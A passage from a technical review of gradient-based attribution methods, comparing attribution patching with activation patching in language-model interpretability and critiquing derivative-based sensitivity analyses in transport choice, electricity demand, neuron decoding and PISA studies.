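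Their method nevertheless did well at recovering known circuits, the sets of components and edges that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for a task. It outperformed ACDC, an automated search that removes edges by direct patching, on two of three tasks. A method can find the right edges without estimating their effects accurately, as long as important edges score higher than unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues caution that the circuits found by people are imperfect.

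Agreement was even weaker in a model for controlling robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared activation patching with attribution patching in models that turn images and written instructions into movements. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods was 0.089 (p = 0.49). These figures imply a sample of about 60 effects, which is enough to rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one. For "directional" changes, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but activation patching gave a negative effect.

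### Two corrections for missed components

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared it with direct patching in random order and several ways of patching components in groups. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including those used to check candidates. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of the methods without derivatives. It did nearly as well on a pair of unrelated text passages as on prompts designed to differ in one detail.

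It still missed some important components, especially queries and keys, for the reason shown in the attention example. The first correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, then uses derivatives only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the correct change in attention weight, −0.50, which the method multiplies by the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight. The extra computation for all queries and keys together is less than two forward passes.

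The second correction deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the second effect is misestimated as −1.0, the estimated total is zero and the component is ranked as having no effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the derivatives through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the later layer gives the component a score of 1.0, so its average is no longer zero.

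On a prompt asking which country a city is in, this second correction recovered three neurons with large effects in the 12-billion-parameter model. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, the correction mattered less, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. In that setting, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons.

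They measured how well the method ranks components, not how closely the estimated effects match the true ones. They also offer a way to check for missed components by patching random groups of low-scoring ones and using the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have overlooked.

### Several gradients instead of one

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Their method blends the input vectors of the two prompts in five steps, computes the derivatives at each step and averages them. They tested it on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, including indirect object identification, matching a verb to its subject, and naming the country of a capital city. On every task, the method's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from direct patching, higher than the correlation for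 a single gradient.

The averaged scores did better than the single gradient among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for finding a circuit. Their errors were about the same size, and they ranked the full set of 32,491 edges less accurately.

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods mainly by faithfulness. To measure it, they keep the edges in the circuit, replace all the others with their values from the second prompt, and calculate

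faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_second)/(M_original − M_second),

where M_circuit is the metric for the circuit, and M_original and M_second are the metrics for the whole model on the two prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's performance, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the second prompt.

Circuits found with averaged gradients were at least as faithful as those found with a single gradient. The difference was large for verb agreement, where the single gradient missed the edge from the input to the first MLP and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. On indirect object identification, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the usual metric, while circuits from direct patching soon passed 0.8. The smallest single-gradient circuit that contained 90% of the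 known circuit's components for this task had a faithfulness of zero, so resemblance to a known circuit is a poor substitute for testing whether a circuit works.

Averaging only the gradients at the two original prompts takes less computation than the five-step version and did about as well on every task except verb agreement. Much of the benefit may come from including the second prompt, where a component saturated at the first can have a much larger slope.

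Averaging also makes attribution patching usable with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far a patch moves the model's probabilities from the original ones. This divergence is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so its first derivatives are all zero there and ordinary attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. At the blended inputs, the derivatives are generally not zero.

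### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced relevance patching in *RelP*. It needs the same three passes as attribution patching, but replaces the derivative with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. This pass treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants. For the MLP activation functions, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

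Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, in eight models from four families. Its results were closer to those of direct patching than attribution patching's were, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with direct patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

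A few extreme values can dominate a correlation, so this jump may come from a small number of components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error in attribution patching. The errors were consistent across sets of prompts, so measuring those few components directly on some prompts can correct the estimates on others.

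*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a second-order term, half the second derivative times the square of the change, which doubles the number of backward passes. Its theory predicts large errors for indirect object identification in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and small errors for the same task in GPT-2.

The attention example shows how differently these approaches treat saturation. The table gives their estimates when the attention score falls from 8 to 0, with each method applied directly to the score:

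| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.50 |
| Attribution patching | −0.003 |
| With second-order term | −0.013 |
| Average of five gradients | −0.30 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | −1.00 |
| Attention weight recomputed | −0.50 |
| Attention weight held constant | 0 |

The second-order term hardly helps because the curvature is also tiny at a score of 8. It should be more useful where the curvature is moderate than in a flat region. Relevance patching corresponds to the last row. It ignores every effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, though such effects are part of the known circuit for indirect object identification. According to Nanda, some heads in that circuit use information about which name is repeated to attend to the other name.

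### Benchmark results

Most of these papers use their own tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare the methods on the same tasks and measures. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and it uses the language models GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 Small answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so the harder tasks are meaningful only for larger models.

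Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of each. Mueller and colleagues summarise the results with two scores. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between this curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the model. Some components make a model worse at a task, so a circuit that leaves them out can reach a faithfulness of 1.3, which improves the first score and worsens the second.

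Attribution methods and methods that train a mask (a set of numbers that determine how much of each edge to keep) did best at finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method had found the right edges in that model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by removing components whose contributions were unstable.

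### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, makes first-order effects exact by changing the model being differentiated. It replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, units that are each meant to represent one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, it then fixes every attention weight and normalisation factor at its value in the original run.

The signal now passes from one feature to the next only through additions and multiplications by constants, so the input to a later feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones, plus a constant and terms that correct for the substitute's errors. Each contribution equals the earlier feature's value times a derivative, which doesn't change with the size of the signal. Researchers can draw the contributions as a graph leading from the prompt to the answer.

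Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9997 to a token that supplies a value of 2, and the other tokens supply nothing. The method correctly traces a contribution of 1.9993 back to that value. Suppose also that an earlier feature raised the token's attention score from 0 to 8. Without this feature the head would output 1, so the feature accounts for about half of the output, but the method gives it no credit because it holds the attention weight fixed. The graph shows what information the head moved, but not why the head attended to that token.

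The explanation is also incomplete because the error terms are parts of the original computation that the features don't explain. Features also have thresholds, and removing one feature in the real model can switch others on or off or change the attention weights. A researcher therefore has to test a proposed explanation by intervening in the original model.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used derivatives to interpret a model's internal values as words. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes their tool, the Jacobian lens, as measuring an internal value's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts.

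An averaged Jacobian is a fixed matrix. If its outputs are the logits, multiplying an internal vector by this matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the vector tends to make more likely later on. Averaging reduces the influence of any single context, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to reduce the influence of any one copy. It can also hide an effect that is positive in some contexts and negative in others.

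Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they found with this tool the J-space. They argue that it resembles the global workspace proposed in a theory of the brain, where a small amount of information becomes available for reporting, reasoning and other uses, while most processing remains automatic. The lens is designed to find representations that the model can put into words, so the model's ability to report them is not independent evidence for the resemblance. The other properties of a workspace needed separate tests.

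Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, its model Claude can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally, spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

These interventions are stronger evidence than the derivatives, which only identified the representations to test. The blocking experiment suggests that the J-space has a special role to the extent that blocking other representations of similar size harms the same abilities less. The lens could also miss a representation that strongly affects the model's behaviour without favouring any particular word.

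### What patching itself measures

Close agreement with activation patching shows only that an estimate predicts the result of one particular replacement, for one metric and one set of prompts. Suppose a component detects that the text is in English and has the same value for both prompts. Activation patching and attribution patching then agree because both give exactly zero, although setting the component to zero might ruin the output.

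Mueller and colleagues point out that, in indirect object identification, using a second prompt with a randomly chosen new name tests how the model prefers the correct name to a random one, rather than how it generates the correct name. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning by Chan and colleagues that replacing a component's value with zero can make the model fail even when the component is unimportant, because zero may lie outside the component's normal range.

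The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the correct answer. Replacing one component's value in the original run with its value from the second prompt has no effect, because the other component still works. Putting either component's original value into the run on the second prompt restores the answer. If the model needs both A and B, the first patch breaks the answer and the second does not restore it. Nanda therefore distinguishes tests of whether a component is necessary from tests of whether it is sufficient.

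The metric can also change the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that most effects add up in logits but not in probabilities. Probabilities hardly change once the model is nearly certain, as also happens in image classifiers. Mueller and colleagues use the difference in logits, as Zhang and Nanda (2024) recommend in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

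Attribution patching can be right about a component even when activation patching disagrees. In GPT-2 Small, some backup heads take over when another head fails, so patching that head may have little effect even though the model normally relies on it. Nanda notes that attribution patching may still flag such heads, because a linear estimate doesn't fully capture the compensation. A researcher who suspects this can patch the head and its backups together and see whether the result changes.

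## Applied studies in science and economics

Applied researchers usually want to learn about something outside the network, such as how travellers respond to fares. An attribution-patching estimate can be checked by rerunning the language model, but rerunning a network can't show whether it has learned the right relationship. Applied researchers mostly compare the network's sensitivities with expert expectations or earlier studies, and only occasionally run an independent test.

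### Travel choices in Singapore

Transport planners want to know how many people would stop driving if it cost more, and how much travellers would pay to save time. They usually estimate both with a multinomial logit model. This model gives each travel option a utility, which is a weighted sum of cost, travel time and other attributes, and uses softmax to convert the utilities into choice probabilities. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, replaced the weighted sums with a deep network and calculated the same quantities from its derivatives.

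An elasticity here is the relative sensitivity of a choice probability. The value of travel time is the derivative of that probability with respect to time divided by its derivative with respect to cost. Suppose an extra minute lowers the probability of driving by 0.009 and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.020. A minute then has the same effect as $0.45, so an hour is worth $27. In a simple logit model, this ratio equals the weight for time divided by the weight for cost, so it is the same for every traveller, but in a neural network it can differ from person to person.

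The data came from a 2017 survey in which 2,073 people chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle in hypothetical situations. Wang and colleagues used 8,418 of these choices and 25 inputs. They tried 100 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings an analyst fixes before training, and selected the most accurate, a network with five hidden layers. They then trained that network another 100 times on the same data. On average, it predicted choices 5 to 8 percentage points more accurately than the logit model.

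| Option | Elasticity with respect to | Average | Standard deviation between trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 |
| Public transport | Fare | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| Public transport | Time in vehicle | −1.6 | 9.0 |
| Ride-hailing | Cost | −4.5 | 8.9 |
| Driving | Cost | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Driving | Time in vehicle | −3.2 | 7.4 |

All 14 average elasticities for an option's own cost or time were negative, as expected, but each had a standard deviation larger than the average's absolute value. If the elasticities for driving cost were roughly normally distributed, about 35% of the networks would predict more driving when driving becomes more expensive.

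Wang and colleagues describe the averages as reasonable and larger than typical logit elasticities, but they give no logit elasticities for the same survey. Their logit model also seems to be a weak benchmark. It estimated the driving share at 68.6%, compared with 46.9% for the networks and an actual share of 44.5%. A logit model with a constant for each option, fitted by maximum likelihood, reproduces the shares in its training data exactly, so such a large error suggests a problem with the fit or the calculation of the shares.

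The effects on competing options were less plausible. If ride-hailing becomes more expensive, people should switch to the alternatives, so the elasticities of those alternatives should be positive. In the published table, 16 of the 56 such elasticities are negative. For example, the elasticity of walking with respect to the cost of ride-hailing averaged −2.4 over 100 trainings, with a standard deviation of 7.6. The standard error of that average is 0.76, so random variation between trainings is unlikely to explain the wrong sign, and more trainings probably wouldn't correct it.

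In one of the networks, the median value of time was $26.8 an hour in the training data and $27.8 in the test data. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies imply values between $5.7 and $70. This is weak confirmation, because the range is wide and they calculated it from the average wage in the United States, although the survey took place in Singapore. The network also gave a sizeable share of people a negative value of time, which would mean they would pay for a longer journey.

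Like relative sensitivity, the value of time becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the cost derivative in the example were −0.002 instead of −0.020, the value of time would be $270 an hour, and at +0.002 it would be −$270. If both derivatives have the wrong sign, the ratio is positive and looks normal, so an analyst should check the two signs separately.

### Why the trainings disagreed

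Wang and colleagues trace the unreliable results to the hyperparameters, the many different solutions that training can reach, and irregularities in small regions of the input space.

The hyperparameters had a large effect. With some of the 100 combinations, the predicted probability of driving didn't change at all with the cost of driving. Choosing the combination with the most accurate predictions avoided many of these failures.

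Even with fixed hyperparameters, training can produce different networks. Unlike the loss of a logit model, which has a single minimum, a deep network's loss has many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Three of the networks had accuracies of 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6%, yet their curves of driving probability against cost were very different. The retrained networks in the NeuralSens experiment agreed much better, but their data had only three independent inputs and almost no noise.

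The curves also contained local irregularities. In the first of the three networks, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In the third, the probability began to rise steeply above $25, where there were few training cases.

Averaging reduced these problems. The average curve of the 100 networks fell most between about $5 and $20 and rose only slightly above $25. Averages over people were also stable, and predicted market shares typically varied by only one or two percentage points between trainings. But averaging can't remove an error that most networks share, so above $20 the averaged curves still showed people leaving public transport as driving became more expensive. The variation between trainings also understates total uncertainty, because all the networks learned from the same survey responses.

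### Penalising implausible slopes

Training can discourage slopes with the wrong sign. In *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) added a penalty to the loss whenever an increase in an option's own cost or time raised its predicted probability. They used surveys of actual trips in Chicago and London and trained each network ten times. In one test, they trained the networks on trips with lower driving costs and tested them on the 20% with the highest.

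The table shows their results on test data. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the travellers' actual choices, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. A slope counts as plausible if the probability of an option falls when its cost rises slightly.

| Training data | Log-likelihood, no penalty | Log-likelihood, penalty | Plausible slopes, no penalty | Plausible slopes, penalty |
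|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 7,000 trips | −1,351.9 | −1,344.3 | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| London, 7,000 trips | −1,292.0 | −1,288.6 | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Chicago, 800 trips | −375.1 | −367.9 | 66.4% | 98.5% |
| London, 800 trips | −322.6 | −328.8 | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| Chicago, cheaper trips | −1,356.1 | −1,243.5 | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| London, cheaper trips | −1,137.9 | −1,110.4 | 18.5% | 96.8% |

The penalty made the slopes more plausible in all six tests and improved the fit in five, although the fit in the large London sample improved by less than it varied between training runs. The fit got worse in the small London sample, but penalising the slopes of the utilities instead of the probabilities improved both the fit and the plausibility of the slopes there. The slopes improved most on expensive trips, where the networks had to extrapolate.

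Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the size of all derivatives, a common way to make networks smoother. This penalty shrinks correct slopes as well as wrong ones. In the large Chicago sample, it lowered the proportion of plausible slopes to between 71% and 86%, depending on the version, and slightly worsened the fit.

After training with a sign penalty, a correct sign is no longer evidence that the network found the effect in the data, because the analyst imposed it. The better fit on new trips suggests that the assumption about signs was true and helped the network to generalise, but it doesn't show that the sizes of the elasticities are right.

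The penalty covered only the effect of an option's cost or time on that same option, and newer models still sometimes get the effects on the alternatives wrong. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) builds assumptions about substitution into the network, but some versions still predict that a longer car journey makes people less likely to cycle. Effects on the same option can also be wrong. In *DeepLogit* (2025), two route-choice networks predicted that a longer ride would make a route more attractive on trips of under 40 minutes. A monotonic network rules out wrong cost signs because its construction forces the probability of choosing an option to fall as its cost rises. However, *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) notes that analysts must still calculate the value of time from such a network's gradients, separately for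 each observation.

### Electricity demand in Madrid

The Madrid example from the NeuralSens article is much simpler. Pizarroso and colleagues trained one network with five hidden units on daily data from July 2007 to November 2012. It predicted electricity demand from the average temperature and a measure of usual electricity use for that day of the week. As described earlier, the sensitivity to temperature was negative in winter and positive in summer.

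A plot of demand against temperature, made without the network, has the same U shape. This supports the change of sign, although it comes from the same data and doesn't separate temperature from other seasonal influences. Pizarroso and colleagues didn't test whether temperature or the day of the week matters more, so any ranking of the two inputs lacks independent confirmation.

### Neurons for decoding wrist movement

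In *Ensemble Fractional Sensitivity*, Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010) tested their ranking of neurons. They wanted to select neurons for a brain–machine interface, which converts brain activity into commands for a device. Their data came from the motor areas of two rhesus monkeys that reached for a bar set at 45, 90 or 135 degrees. A network with one hidden layer predicted the wrist angle from the neurons' firing rates.

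For each neuron, they averaged the absolute derivative over the trials and divided it by the total for all neurons. They then averaged this share over ten networks, each trained on a different random selection of trials. To test the ranking, they trained decoders on different numbers of neurons from one monkey. With the 21 highest-ranked neurons, average accuracy was about 90%, compared with about 80% for 21 neurons chosen at random or by their change in firing rate. Dropping neurons one at a time to see how accuracy changed gave a similarly good ranking but required more computation.

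Singhal and colleagues also mixed the real neurons with simulated ones that fired at random. When only 10% of the neurons were real, a single network identified 52% of the real ones in the first monkey and 53% in the second, while the ten networks together identified 83% in both.

These tests are good evidence that the ranking helps with decoding, but neurons that fire independently of everything else are easy to reject. The researchers recorded only a few neurons per session and combined recordings from different sessions, which removes any noise the neurons share. In simultaneous recordings, a neuron could rank highly merely because it cancels noise in another neuron, as the suppressor variables did in the simulations.

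### School problems and PISA scores

Daşbaşi (2025), in *Dynamic modeling of PISA achievement scores*, used average absolute derivatives to rank nine school problems by their influence on Türkiye's results in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The inputs were the percentages of households that reported each problem in a national survey. Only five rounds of PISA fell within the period, so Daşbaşi interpolated linearly between them to produce 141 rows of data. The network had nine hidden tanh units and 120 adjustable parameters. It fitted the data almost perfectly, but Daşbaşi acknowledges that this is mainly because the interpolated data are so smooth.

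School administration ranked first, with 18.9% of the total sensitivity, followed by the quality of education (16.7%), educational equipment (15.8%) and registration procedures (15.0%). Daşbaşi reports no independent test of this ranking.

The ranking of the inputs depends on their scale. The derivatives measure the effect of a one-percentage-point change in an input, but complaints about administration varied much less over the years than complaints about equipment, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 4.5 points. If we multiply each average derivative by the input's standard deviation, equipment comes first with 23% and administration falls to fourth with 10%.

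The absolute values also hide a change of sign. Daşbaşi published the network's weights, which reproduce the article's predicted mathematics scores for 2009 and 2018. For each additional percentage point of households reporting problems with equipment, the predicted score rises by about 3 points at the 2009 inputs but falls by about 22 points at the 2018 inputs. The published average of 2.8 does not show how large the 2018 effect is.

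### From a model's response to a cause

A derivative describes how the network's prediction responds to an input. Even if the network predicts perfectly, this can differ from the causal effect, which is how the real outcome would change if someone altered the real quantity.

Suppose economic hardship lowers test scores and also leads more parents to complain about school equipment, while the equipment makes no difference to scores. A network given data on complaints but not on hardship will learn to predict lower scores when complaints are higher. Its predictions will be accurate as long as hardship keeps affecting both. But if the government buys new equipment, complaints will fall and scores will stay the same. Poor results could also make parents complain more.

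Daşbaşi writes that the network doesn't imply causal dynamics, but suggests that improving school administration may raise PISA scores and that policymakers could use the ranking to set priorities. The derivatives don't support this advice. Even if administration did affect scores, better administration would probably also simplify registration, which the derivative holds fixed.

More accurate derivatives wouldn't solve the problem, because they don't add information about how the data arose. The problem is less serious for the Singapore survey, because its designers chose the costs and times in each scenario. If they varied these independently of the respondents' characteristics, an accurate derivative would estimate a causal effect on stated choices, though people may choose differently when they have to pay. The Chicago and London surveys recorded real trips, and people who pay a lot for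 parking may differ from other drivers in ways the data don't include. Whether the relationship is causal matters less for Singhal and colleagues, because a neuron can be useful for decoding movement without causing it.

### Weak and strong confirmation

Agreement with experts is weak evidence that a network's derivatives are accurate. Even a crude model usually predicts that higher prices reduce demand, so a derivative's correct sign doesn't show that its size is accurate. Researchers may also retrain a network until its results look sensible. The Madrid and PISA studies each present the derivatives of a single network, so readers can't tell whether retraining would have given different ones.

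A case study can show that a method is practical and suggest relationships to investigate. It can also expose a faulty model, because a clear conflict with a well-established relationship is more informative than agreement. For example, a network that predicts much more driving when costs rise above $25 is almost certainly wrong in that range.

### Practical safeguards

Analysts should report derivatives in raw units, such as percentage points of probability per dollar, alongside any standardised measure. The Madrid code divides demand by 10 and temperature by 100 and then standardises the inputs, so the plotted sensitivities must be converted back to get gigawatt-hours per degree.

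Researchers should train several networks, if possible on different samples of the data. Singhal and colleagues found that ten networks gave nearly the same ranking as 500. But ten would be far too few for the Singapore elasticities. The elasticity for driving cost had a standard deviation of 5.0 between trainings, so estimating its average with a standard error of 0.2 would take 625 networks.

Analysts should also report the distribution of the derivatives as well as their mean. For a ratio such as the value of time, the median is safer than the mean, and analysts should report the proportion of negative values with it.

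Finally, an analyst can change an input and rerun the model. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (2026) raises the cost or time of one option by 1% of its observed range and counts how often the probability of choosing that option falls. The test works on any model an analyst can query. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) uses a larger increase, one standard deviation, which may be closer to a real policy change.

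A derivative can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change in an input. In Daşbaşi's network, the derivative at the 2018 inputs implies that a rise of three percentage points in complaints about equipment would lower the mathematics score by about 67 points. Rerunning the network with that change gives a drop of about 18 points, because the hidden unit responsible for most of the slope saturates.
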